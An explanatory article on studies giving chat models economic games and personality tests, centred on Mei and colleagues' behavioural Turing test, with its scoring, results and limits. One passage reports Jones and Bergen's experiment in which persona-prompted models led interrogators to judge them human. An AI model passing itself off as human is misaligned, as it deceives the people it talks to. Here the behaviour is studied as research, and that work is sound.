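# Do language models that pass tests of trust, cooperation and personality have human-like psychology?

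## What do these tests measure, and what could a pass mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since about 2023, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have given these assistants tests designed for people. Some are personality questionnaires, and others are behavioural games, which are short decision tasks with payoffs that measure tendencies such as trust, generosity or cooperation. Several models scored within the human range, often towards its generous end, but researchers disagree about what such scores show. If a person gives half her money to a stranger and also describes herself as soft-hearted, most psychologists would infer that she is kinder than average. The same inference is weaker for a program that learned from vast amounts of text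 in which people describe being kind.

### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, on a very large collection of documents, much of it from the internet. The model learns to give a high probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Given the question "Do you trust strangers?", it may continue with an answer or with more survey questions. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which answers users as an assistant. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) write in *A Turing Test* that OpenAI post-trained GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT that year, by showing it example responses, having human evaluators rank its outputs from best to worst, and training it on those rankings. The researchers knew of no evidence that OpenAI had trained the models they tested to play economic games in any particular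 way.

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, because it computes a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. A model may therefore give a stranger $50 on one run and $40 on the next, so researchers repeat the question to see how much the answers vary. Mei and colleagues mostly used 30 separate sessions per question. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran 100 trials per condition. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) used only three, a small number for answers that vary this much.

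A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. One in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* begins "You are a helpful and cooperative individual who values teamwork", so cooperation would be unsurprising. Leaving out the persona does not make the test neutral either. In the games of Mei and colleagues, the chat opened with OpenAI's standard instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", so the model had been told to be helpful before play began. For the personality questionnaire, they left that instruction blank. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) includes a variant for another decision task that tells the model to act as a human decision maker. An experimenter who wants the model's "own" choice therefore has to decide which of these setups counts as the default.

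### The six games

Mei and colleagues used six games. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tasks for comparing models with people, gives the full wording and stakes of the games. The last column below assumes a player who cares only about their own money.

| Game and role | Decision | Tendency researchers read from it | Choice that maximises own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
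| Dictator | Split $100 with another player, who has no say | Altruism | Give $0 |
| Ultimatum, proposer | Offer part of $100; if the other player refuses, both get nothing | Fairness | The offer that best trades cost against the risk of refusal |
| Ultimatum, responder | Name the smallest offer you would accept | Fairness, spite | Accept $1 |
| Trust, investor | Send any part of $100 to a banker; the sum triples on the way | Trust | Depends on what the banker will return; $0 if the banker is selfish |
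| Trust, banker | Return any part of the tripled sum | Fairness, altruism, reciprocity | Return $0 |
| Public goods | Put any part of $20 into a shared project with three others | Cooperation, altruism, free-riding | Contribute $0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, five rounds | Cooperate or defect, at the same time as a partner | Cooperation, reciprocity, strategic reasoning | Defect in any single round |
| Bomb risk | Open any number of 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb | Risk aversion | Open 50 |

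The dictator game is the easiest of these to interpret, because the recipient can do nothing and a selfish player has no reason to give. The ultimatum game is harder to interpret, because an even split may come from fairness or from prudence. A responder who cares only about money should accept $1, since the alternative is nothing, but fewer than a fifth of the human players in Mei and colleagues' data would go that low. A selfish proposer who expects refusals will therefore offer a good deal more than $1. Comparing the offer with the same player's choice in the dictator game helps to show which motive is behind it.

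Suppose an investor in the trust game starts with $100 and sends $50 to the banker, who receives triple that amount, $150. If the banker returns half, the investor finishes with $125 and the banker with $75. If the banker keeps everything, the investor finishes with $50. The investor profits whenever the banker returns more than a third of the tripled sum. According to *Take the Money and Run*, economists devised the game to measure trust and to show how much cooperation depends on people repaying good treatment at a cost to themselves. But people may also invest a large amount because they like gambling or want to make the banker richer.

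The public goods game has four players with $20 each, and every player receives half of the total that the group contributes:

payoff = (20 − own contribution) + 0.5 × total contributions

| What the four players do | Each full contributor ends with | Each player who keeps everything ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute $20 | $40 | – |
| Three contribute, one keeps | $30 | $50 |
| One contributes, three keep | $10 | $30 |
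| Nobody contributes | – | $20 |

For every dollar a player contributes, that player and each of the other three get 50 cents. Each player therefore loses 50 cents on every dollar they contribute, whatever the others do, but the group ends up twice as rich if everyone contributes as it does if nobody does.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure with two players and two choices. If both cooperate, each earns $400, and if both defect, each earns $300. If only one defects, the defector earns $700 and the partner nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. When the players know there will be five rounds, the textbook argument starts with the last, where both defect because no later round remains in which cooperation could be rewarded. Cooperating in the fourth round then can't change what happens in the fifth, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning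 applies back to the first. Real partners may not play this way. Against one who cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, a selfish player earns $2,300 by cooperating four times and defecting at the end, but only $1,900 by defecting throughout. Cooperation in round one can therefore be self-interested as well as kind, which is presumably why Mei and colleagues list strategic reasoning among the things the game involves.

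The bomb game involves no other player. Someone who opens k boxes earns k points with probability (100 − k)/100 and otherwise gets zero, so the expected payoff is k × (100 − k)/100. That is 9 points for ten boxes, 25 for fifty and 9 for ninety. Researchers count a player who opens fewer than fifty as risk-averse.

Experimenters usually pay people for at least some of their choices. Nobody can pay a chat model, so Mei and colleagues asked their models how they would behave with fictitious money. Experiments with human players also raise doubts about realism. Harrison and El Mouden (2011) point out in *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour* that players normally divide money the experimenter has just given them, and that it is unclear how far such behaviour carries over to a world where people have to earn it.

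### The Big Five and how psychologists score a questionnaire

The Big Five are the five broad traits that standard personality tests measure. People who score high on openness tend to be imaginative and intellectual; on conscientiousness, careful and organised; on extraversion, sociable and talkative; on agreeableness, gentle and cooperative; on neuroticism, anxious and insecure. Everyone gets a score on each trait rather than being sorted into a type.

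Mei and colleagues used a common version with 50 statements, such as "I am the life of the party", ten for each trait. The respondent rates each statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and the ten ratings for a trait add up to a score between 10 and 50. This is a self-report test, so the psychologist records what respondents say about themselves and doesn't observe their behavior.

Some statements are worded in reverse. Agreeing with "I don't talk a lot" indicates less extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before adding it to the total. Including reverse-worded statements guards against people who agree with everything. If a trait has five statements worded each way, a respondent who answers 5 to all ten scores 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, the midpoint. If all ten were worded the same way, that respondent would score 50, the maximum.

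Reliability is the consistency of a score. One check is to give the test again later. Another is internal consistency, whether answers to the statements on one trait rise and fall together across respondents, and the usual statistic for that is Cronbach's alpha. For k statements,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

If the ten answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is 0. If they are perfectly positively correlated and have equal variances, alpha is 1. *MindShift* (2025) reports alphas mostly around 0.8 for chat models on the MMPI, a long clinical personality inventory, close to the human figure.

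A reliable test can still have low construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is named after. *MindShift* treats its alphas, along with other checks, as support for the test's validity in models, but the alphas themselves are weak evidence. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) points out that a trait and a response bias can each raise reliability by producing consistent differences between respondents. If some respondents agree with everything and others with nothing, ten statements for which agreement always indicates extraversion will yield a high alpha but no information about extraversion. If half of the statements are reversed, the bias shows up as a conflict between the two halves. Comparing people with models also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the statements relate to the trait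 in the same way in both groups.

### Why psychologists accept these tests for people

Researchers accept these tests because people get fairly consistent scores when they retake them, and the scores are related to behavior outside the test. That relationship is weaker than the names of the traits suggest.

The best figures are for the games. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, combined data on more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the Norwegian sample, giving in the dictator game correlated 0.22 with contributions in the public goods game, so one choice accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation between the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. People's choices seem more consistent over time. Norwegians who gave nothing in either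 of the first two games cooperated at a rate of about 30% some four months later, compared with roughly 50% for those who had given part of their money and 60% for those who had given all of it. Reigstad and colleagues also class 70.8% of individual responses as highly stable, but two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would be close enough to meet that standard about 55% of the time.

How people describe themselves is also related to how they play. In the Norwegian data, people who agreed more strongly that "most people are to be trusted" gave and contributed more. The evidence for the Big Five is less consistent. *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* cites several studies that link politeness, one aspect of agreeableness, to fair division in the dictator game. *Shyness Weakens the Agreeableness-Prosociality Association via Social Self-Efficacy*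 cites support for a link between agreeableness and generosity, but also several studies that found no link or a negative one in the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. A weak relationship is still useful to psychologists for comparing groups, but it is a poor basis for predicting what one respondent will do.

### What counts as one respondent

If thirty people each play the dictator game once, their answers vary because the people differ, which statisticians call between-subject variation. Running one model thirty times produces variation within a single subject, caused by the random draw of tokens. Mei and colleagues found that their models' choices clustered more tightly than the human ones, but they note that one person's answers to the same question, asked thirty times, might cluster just as tightly.

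A thousand runs of one model measure that model's tendency under that wording very precisely, but they are still a sample of one for any claim about chat models in general. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) follows the usual practice and treats each model as one individual. This choice also matters for reliability, because alpha describes how answers vary together across respondents. A researcher who computes it over repeated runs of one model learns only whether that model's random fluctuations on different questions move together.

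Some researchers want to simulate a population instead, and for them the narrow spread is a defect. In part of their benchmark, Huang and colleagues tell the model to be a person of a stated age, gender and country, then compare the spread of its answers with that of real people. Averaged over nine tasks, with and without such personas, six leading general-purpose models had between 0.53 and 0.70 of the human standard deviation. Centaur-70B, a model that its developers trained further on the results of psychology experiments, reached 0.93. A model can match the human average without matching the spread. If half of a population gives $0 and the other half $50, a model that always gives $25 has the same mean, but no person in that population gives that amount.

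### What a pass could support

A chatbot passes Mei and colleagues' behavioural Turing test if its responses are statistically indistinguishable from those of randomly selected people. At minimum, a pass supports the claim that the chatbot's answers match human answers, which leaves open what produces them. Mei and colleagues mostly limit themselves to this claim. They write that the models act "as if" they had certain preferences, and say that they sidestepped the question of whether AI can think. They occasionally go further, for instance when they call the score differences between two versions of ChatGPT "consistent with each chatbot having a distinct personality".

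A personality in the ordinary sense requires at least a stable disposition, meaning a tendency that shows across wordings, tasks and separate conversations, whatever produces it. Thirty sessions with identical wording test only for consistency across conversations. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) cites work that found stable, mostly prosocial traits in chat models over time, and other work in which rewording the questions without changing their meaning, or reordering the answer options, changed scores substantially. Both findings can be right, since repeating a question and rephrasing it are different tests. People's choices correlate only modestly from game to game, so it would be odd to demand perfect consistency from a model. A stable disposition also need not be human-like, since a model that gave exactly half in every game, however the game was phrased, would be more consistent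 than any person.

The most ambitious claim is that the model has a human-like mechanism, meaning that a process inside it produces the behaviour in the way the corresponding process does in people. These tests do not address whether the model feels anything. Li and Shirado's work shows how easily a match in behaviour suggests a match in mechanism. In an earlier experiment, people who decided quickly in a public goods game cooperated more. The researchers concluded that cooperation is intuitive and selfishness is calculated, though others dispute this. Li and Shirado found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, which cooperated less when they made it work through intermediate steps. They also warn that AI need not follow human cognitive patterns, because the underlying mechanisms differ so much. To show that the same process is behind both patterns, someone would have to look inside the model, change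 the part thought to produce its choices, and see whether those choices change.

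## What did the behavioural Turing test of ChatGPT find?

GPT-4 passed Mei and colleagues' behavioural Turing test on average, and the older GPT-3.5 failed it. The study, *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2024. It tested versions from March 2023, and OpenAI has since moved on to other models, so the scores describe only older systems. Most readers would not guess from the test's name what counted as passing.

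### The models and the people

Mei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo (GPT-3.5 from here on) and GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface, which let them question the same fixed version of each model every time. They usually collected 30 valid answers from each model, but collected 80 for the bomb game and 90 for the prisoner's dilemma. They also tested the free and paid web versions of ChatGPT for comparison.

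The human data cover 108,314 people. Of these, 88,595 played the games between 2015 and 2023 on MobLab, a platform for running economics experiments in classrooms, and most were college or high-school students. The players came from 59 countries, though more than half of the sessions took place in the United States. The other 19,719 people answered the Big Five questionnaire for the non-profit Open-Source Psychometrics Project. Because the two datasets are separate, the study can't show how a person with a given personality score would have played.

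### How a machine passes

The researchers run the test without a human judge. For one role in one game, such as the dictator in the dictator game, they draw at random one choice from the machine's sessions and one from the human data. Whichever choice is more common among people wins. If the two are equally common, usually because they are the same choice, the result is a tie. They repeat this 10,000 times, and as a benchmark they also match people against people. GPT-4 passed in the sense that it won or tied against a person more often than a second person did.

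Suppose 50% of people choose option A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A machine that always picks A beats everyone who chose B or C and ties with everyone who chose A, so it wins 50% of the time and never loses. A second randomly drawn person in the machine's place would win 31% of the time, by choosing A against B or C (0.5 × 0.5 = 25%) or B against C (0.3 × 0.2 = 6%). That person would also lose 31% of the time and tie 38%. The machine therefore appears more human than a real person, although its choices show none of the variety that people's do. A machine that reproduced the 50–30–20 split exactly would do no better than the second person.

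Mei and colleagues point out in a footnote that a better-informed judge would reach the opposite verdict. If the judge knows that the machine always picks A, then whenever the two choices differ, the player who picked A must be the machine. They write that such a machine would always lose, but the judge can't tell the players apart when both pick A, so in the example the machine would lose half of the comparisons and tie the other half. The researchers preferred the uninformed judge because Turing's interrogator had no special knowledge of how the machine behaves. That is a fair reading of Turing, but anyone who has used ChatGPT for a week has some of this knowledge.

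### Results game by game

Averaged over the eight roles, GPT-4 won 45.2% of its comparisons and lost 31.3%. A second person won 39.5% and lost 39.5%. GPT-3.5 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%.

| Role | GPT-4's most common choice | GPT-4 wins | Ties | GPT-4 loses | A second person wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Give $50 | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% | 39.7% |
| Ultimatum, proposer | Offer $50 | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 39.6% |
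| Ultimatum, responder | Accept $1 | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% | 41.3% |
| Trust, investor | Send $50 | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 42.4% |
| Trust, banker | Return $100 of $150 | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 41.3% |
| Public goods | Contribute $10 | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 42.9% |
| Bomb risk | Open 50 boxes | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 43.7% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | Cooperate | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 24.8% |

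As proposer in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 behaved exactly like the machine that always picks A. It offered $50 in every session, and it never lost the Turing test because $50 was also the most common human offer.

GPT-4 also gave $50 in every dictator session. The tie rate implies that about a fifth of people did the same, while about a third chose a single, more popular amount, almost certainly $0. GPT-3.5 most often gave $30 and averaged $35, which is closer than $50 to the human average of $26. But the score depends on how common a choice is among people, not on how close it is to their average, and few people give amounts like $30. GPT-3.5 therefore lost 75.4% of its comparisons in this role, while GPT-4 lost 33.9%.

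The averages are therefore worth seeing separately. Mei and colleagues give some of them directly, and the others follow from the payoffs they report.

| Average choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given as dictator, of $100 | $26 | $35 | $50 |
| Sent as investor, of $100 | $44 | $36 | $46 |
| Returned as banker, of $150 | $59 | $113 | $89 |
| Contributed to the public good, of $20 | $9.00 | $11.20 | $10.30 |
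| Cooperated in the first round | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |

Chat models show an altruistic lean in games, meaning that where they differ from the human average, they mostly give, trust and cooperate more. Neither model ever kept everything as dictator or banker or contributed nothing to the public good, though many people did. The lean is large when the models give money away or cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but small in the public goods game. The evidence that they trust more is weak. GPT-4 sent about $2.40 more than people did, a gap of less than two standard errors, and GPT-3.5 sent less than people. (A figure caption in the paper has both models investing more than people on average, which doesn't fit the payoffs.) The paid web version of ChatGPT, described in the paper as closely aligned with GPT-4 overall, sent only about $20.

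GPT-4 looked least human as an investor and in the prisoner's dilemma. As an investor, it sent close to the human average, but it generally sent half, while people tend towards one extreme or the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.1% for people. It wins the comparison with a person only when it defects and the person cooperates (8.3% × 45.1% = 3.8% of pairs), and loses when it cooperates and the person defects (91.7% × 54.9% = 50.3%). Because it cooperated so often, GPT-4 would earn about $205 in the first round against human partners, compared with $345 for the average person.

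When the partner defected in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated switched to defection in the second. In human terms that looks like tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. But a strict tit-for-tat player would have defected in the third round too, because the partner had kept defecting, and 25 of 30 GPT-4 sessions and 14 of 30 GPT-3.5 sessions cooperated. When the partner cooperated in rounds three and four, 25 of 30 GPT-4 sessions also cooperated in the fifth and last round, which strategic self-interest can't easily explain.

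GPT-4's $50 offer in the ultimatum game is harder to interpret as generosity, because it also earned more than human proposers' offers did. About 92% of human responders would accept an even split, so GPT-4 earned about $46 on average, against roughly $34 for human proposers, whose offers were rejected more often. As responder, GPT-4 most often said it would accept $1, with a second peak in its answers at $50.

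In the bomb game, both models most often opened 50 boxes, which was also a common human choice. Mei and colleagues describe GPT-4 as consistently neutral towards risk. That description fits its most common choice better than its full record, because it opened 99 boxes in 13.8% of first rounds. This is odd for a risk-neutral player, since opening 99 boxes yields an expected 1 point and opening 50 yields 25. GPT-3.5 opened fewer boxes after explosions, averaging 26 after one and 15 after two in a row, although each round was independent of the last. People shifted in the same direction, but less.

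Santa Fe Institute's *A test of AI personalities and behavior* repeats the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from humans. That claim applies to one randomly drawn choice at a time. Over 90 sessions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4's cooperation rate of 91.7% is very easy to distinguish from the human rate of 45.1%.

### What wording and earlier roles changed

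The researchers also changed the wording of the games but kept the payoffs the same. GPT-3.5's average gift as dictator rose from $35 to $46 when they asked it to explain its choice, and to $42 when they added the sentence "The game host hands you $100". The evidence for the second effect is weak (p = 0.046, among many comparisons). GPT-4 gave $50 in all of these versions.

GPT-4 was more sensitive to the prompt as a responder in the ultimatum game. It demanded more on average when the prompt stated the proposer's gender than when it didn't. Whether the proposer was a man or a woman made no difference. When prompted to act as a mathematician, GPT-4 changed nearly all of its answers to $1. As a legislator, it asked for $50 in most sessions, though according to the paper's appendix the legislator result was not statistically significant.

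As banker in the trust game, GPT-4 usually returned the original investment plus half the profit when the investor had sent $10 or $50. When the investor had sent the full $100, it more often split the whole tripled sum evenly, which gives the investor less. GPT-3.5 and people did the opposite, returning a larger share when the investment was larger.

Playing one role first also changed how the models played the other. Both models invested more after acting as banker and returned more after acting as investor. GPT-3.5 offered more in the ultimatum game once it had been a responder. GPT-4's offer stayed at $50, but its median demand as responder fell to $15 after it had been a proposer. Mei and colleagues write that the models act "as if" they were learning. A simpler description is that both questions came in the same session, so the model computed its second answer from text that included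 the first exchange. The model itself had not changed, and a new session would begin without that exchange. The researchers call this part of their work "far from systematic".

### How much weight on the other player's money?

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach they call revealed preference. Mei and colleagues applied it to the models by supposing that a player maximises

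utility = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

where b lies between 0 and 1. A player with b = 1 is purely selfish, and one with b = 0 cares only about the partner. At b = 0.5 a dollar counts the same whoever gets it.

A player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma indicates a range for b. Cooperating costs the player $300 and brings the partner $400, whatever the partner does. A player should therefore cooperate if (1 − b) × 400 is greater than b × 300, which means b is below 4/7, or about 0.57. GPT-4's frequent cooperation is consistent with any b below 4/7.

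To estimate b across all the games, the researchers tried values from 0 to 1. For each value they calculated U*, the highest utility a player could expect against partners who choose as people do, and U, the utility that the player's actual choice would bring. The error is the squared shortfall, averaged over choices:

error = average of (1 − U/U*)²

The best b, the one with the smallest error, was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people. This is the basis for the abstract's claim that the chatbots act as if they maximise an average of their own and their partner's payoffs.

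The claim is weaker than it sounds. In the dictator game the two payoffs always add up to $100, so at b = 0.5 every possible split has a utility of exactly 50. A dictator who keeps everything fits b = 0.5 as perfectly as one who gives half. The same is true of the banker, who also divides a fixed sum, and of the public goods game, where a giver loses exactly as much on each dollar as any one partner gains. So in three of the seven roles that involve a partner, the formula gives everybody zero error at b = 0.5, whether they are selfish or generous, which pulls all the estimates towards the middle. The gap between models and people is also only one step on the scale. To two decimal places, GPT-4's average error is 0.03 at both 0.5 and 0.6, while the human error is 0.05 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.6.

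Mei and colleagues recognise that the simple formula ignores how a total is divided, and they add a second one:

utility = (b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)²

Economists call this form constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. The square roots make each extra dollar count for less the more a player already has, so how the money is divided now affects utility. With b = 0.5, an even split of $100 has a utility of 50, while keeping everything has a utility of 25. A player with b = 0.63 would get the most utility by keeping about $74, which is what the average person kept.

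This version distinguishes the players more clearly. In the dictator game, b is estimated at 0.66 for people, 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for GPT-4, using a statistical model in which players usually but not always pick the better option. For the banker, the estimates are 0.48, 0.30 and 0.40, which makes GPT-3.5 the least selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, all three are about 0.56. The CES estimates support the view that the language models lean towards altruism when dividing a sum, but add little evidence about their other decisions.

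In the ultimatum game, b = 1 (pure selfishness) fits both the models and people best, but this doesn't show that either was purely selfish. An even split is close to the best offer for any proposer with b of 0.6 or more, because human responders so often refuse less. A responder who demands less raises both players' expected payoffs, because fewer offers are rejected, so an egoist and an altruist should both demand $1.

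### A disagreeable cooperator

Both models scored within the human range on the Big Five questionnaire. Each number below is the share of human respondents who scored lower than the model.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 5.0% | 37.9% |
| Conscientiousness | 47.1% | 62.7% |
| Extraversion | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| Agreeableness | 17.2% | 32.4% |
| Neuroticism | 45.4% | 41.3% |

Most of these scores are unremarkable, but agreeableness is odd. GPT-4 scored higher than only about a third of people on that trait, and GPT-3.5 higher than about a sixth. Yet agreeableness includes being cooperative, and both models gave away more money than people do.

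Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the study, thinks the two results are compatible. In Stanford University's *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better*, he describes an official who says no very politely, and so is agreeable without being cooperative. He suggests that the chatbot does the reverse, acting for the common good although it "might not do it with as much of a smile". His explanation is possible, and agreeableness is not reliably linked to generous play in people either.

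Other explanations are more mundane. The models answered the questionnaire without the "helpful assistant" instruction they had during the games, so the two tests didn't examine quite the same set-up. The models also gave some invalid answers, which for GPT-4 were most common on agreeableness, at 8.8% of replies. For GPT-3.5, 17.4% of replies were invalid on agreeableness and 29.8% on conscientiousness. The researchers repeated each question until they had 30 valid answers, so the scores don't reflect whatever made the models decline to answer. The percentile also depends on how generously the human volunteers rated themselves, so a model that answered modestly could land in the bottom third without being any less agreeable than they were.

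### What the researchers concluded

Because the models differed from people mostly by being more altruistic and cooperative, Mei and colleagues thought such systems might suit negotiation, dispute resolution, customer service and caregiving. Their main worry was that people's decisions could become less varied if a single chatbot advises enormous numbers of people and its choices cover only a narrow part of the human range.

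Qiaozhu Mei, the study's lead author, made a stronger claim for the method in the University of Michigan's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024). He argued that earlier comparisons had looked at what models say, and that it is no surprise that a program built to predict text says human-sounding things. He thought the games could show how models make decisions. A choice of $50 is more precise than a statement about being generous, and easier to compare with what people do. But the choice is also a piece of text. The model wrote a number in square brackets, with no money at stake, and models learn from the kind of writing that describes many such experiments and their results. Mei's objection to the earlier comparisons therefore applies to the games too.

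Mei and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings as an illustration of a way of testing chatbots, not as representative of chatbots in general. The human players were mostly students, the study used a small selection of games, and it tested only the models available at a time when the technology was changing fast. Jackson told Stanford University that it was unclear how stable the behaviours would be or what the bots would do in other situations.

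### When people are the judges

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran a test much closer to the one Turing described. A human interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The study had 284 participants, and the researchers analysed 1,023 games.

Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Both models had a persona prompt telling them to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. When the prompt was only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, the rates fell to 36% and 38%. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games. In a later run with 15-minute conversations, they picked GPT-5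 with the persona prompt 59% of the time. The earlier paper *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used an easier version, in which each interrogator talked to a single partner, either a person or a machine. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time.

In both GPT-4.5's 73% result and GPT-4's record in the games, a machine beat real people at seeming human. Jones and Bergen explain their result by saying that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of what people and AI are like. A machine can fit an interrogator's idea of people better than a given person does. Mei and colleagues instead compare each choice with the distribution of human choices, and a machine wins by making the most popular one.

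Mei and colleagues, however, mostly studied the choices a chat model makes in its normal role as an assistant, while Jones and Bergen tested whether it could hide that it was an assistant. Without detailed instructions, it usually couldn't. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

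The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned their partner's writing style, and a typo could count in the partner's favour. None of this bears on how a model would divide $100, so a model could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

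## Do other and newer models also lean altruistic?

In 2024, most leading chat models leaned altruistic. Models from five companies mostly split the money evenly in the dictator game and cooperated more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma. Models that reason at length before they answer gave less and usually cooperated much less. By early 2026, cooperation rates ranged across models from almost zero to nearly twice the human rate.

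### The same games with five companies' models

*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated Mei and colleagues' games with 17 models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Several of the researchers, including Mei, had worked on the original study, and they reused its human data, so the new study was more an extension than an independent check. They collected 50 valid answers per game from each model and reported mainly on each company's flagship.

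| Player | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Wins the behavioural Turing test | Ties | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 46.4% | 29.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 29.9% | 17.2% | 52.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 36.3% | 20.2% | 43.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 100% | 41.6% | 22.4% | 36.0% |
| A second person | 45.1% | 39.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |

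Most of the models gave $50 in the dictator game, where people average $26. The gap was much smaller in the other games. As investors in the trust game, Claude sent $53.20 on average, Gemini sent $51.20 and the others mostly sent $50, compared with a human average of $44. In the public goods game, most models contributed $10 of their $20, compared with $9 for people.

Claude and Gemini failed the Turing test by the original study's standard, which requires a model to win or tie more often than a second person would. Xie and colleagues nonetheless write that all the chatbots showed a remarkable ability to pass the test.

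Gemini did badly partly because it was too generous to pass for a person. As proposer in the ultimatum game, it often offered between $90 and $99, and it lost 82.5% of its comparisons in that role. The researchers read this as a particularly strong tendency to altruism, but Gemini may have confused the share to offer with the share to keep, which would produce the same answers. As dictator, it often split the money evenly, and an altruistic player has no reason to offer far more just because the other player can refuse.

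Apart from Gemini, the flagship models made choices more like one another's than like people's. The researchers measured how far one set of choices would have to shift to match another. The four models were between 4.5 and 12.5 from one another, and none came within 20 of the human data. Of all 17 models, a 2023 release of GPT-3.5 came closest to the spread of human choices, probably because its answers varied more.

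*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, by a separate group of researchers, compares models with the same human data. The researchers collected 100 answers per role from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the dictator game, every model except Llama gave more than people did. Only Qwen offered more than people in the ultimatum game. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed exactly half every time, a dollar more than people did, and Qwen contributed less than people. When the researchers asked the models to pick from a list of amounts instead of naming one, 11 of the 20 average choices changed significantly.

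Most people in the human sample are students. If students give less in the dictator game than other adults do, the comparison overstates how much more altruistic the models are than adults in general.

### Is it trust or generosity?

An investor who sends a lot of money may expect repayment or may simply want the banker to have it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, separated the two motives by adding a version of the trust game in which the investor knows the banker can't return anything. As in the usual game, the investor starts with $10 and whatever they send triples. If they send more in the usual game, the extra must come from the hope of repayment.

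The researchers asked GPT-4 to write 53 personas, each with a name, age, job and background, and had every model play as each one. They also told the models to state their beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding.

| Average sent, of $10 | Banker can repay | Banker can't repay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.00 | $3.60 | $2.40 |
| GPT-4 | $6.90 | $6.30 | $0.60 |

When repayment was impossible, GPT-4's personas sent about 90% as much as when it was possible, while people sent 60% as much. The study concludes that GPT-4 anticipates repayment in a human-like way, but the effect is a quarter of the size of the human one and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.05 in a one-tailed test, the more lenient kind). Most of what looks like trust in GPT-4 is therefore better described as giving.

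Other models did not consistently send high amounts. GPT-3.5 sent less than people, while Vicuna-7b, a small open model, sent the most of any model. Smaller models such as Llama-2-13b did not send more when the banker could repay. Every player in this study had a persona prompt, so the results show how GPT-4 plays the game as invented people, which may differ from how it plays as an assistant.

### Cooperation and coordination come apart

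A player who is willing to cooperate can still be bad at coordinating with a partner. In the game Battle of the Sexes, two players want to end up in the same place, but each prefers a different one. Over many rounds, taking turns between the two places would be fair and give both players high scores. Taking turns requires more than goodwill, because each player has to predict the other's next choice.

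In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play repeated games with two players and two options. The models played against each other, scripted strategies that imitate human play, and real people. In the 2023 preprint, the models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They did particularly well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, which reward self-interest, and worse in games that depend on coordination.

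"Doing well" here means earning points. A model that protects itself against defectors does well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so this finding isn't evidence of generosity. It is consistent with Mei and colleagues' games, in which GPT-4 quickly retaliated against defectors.

### Models that reason before they answer

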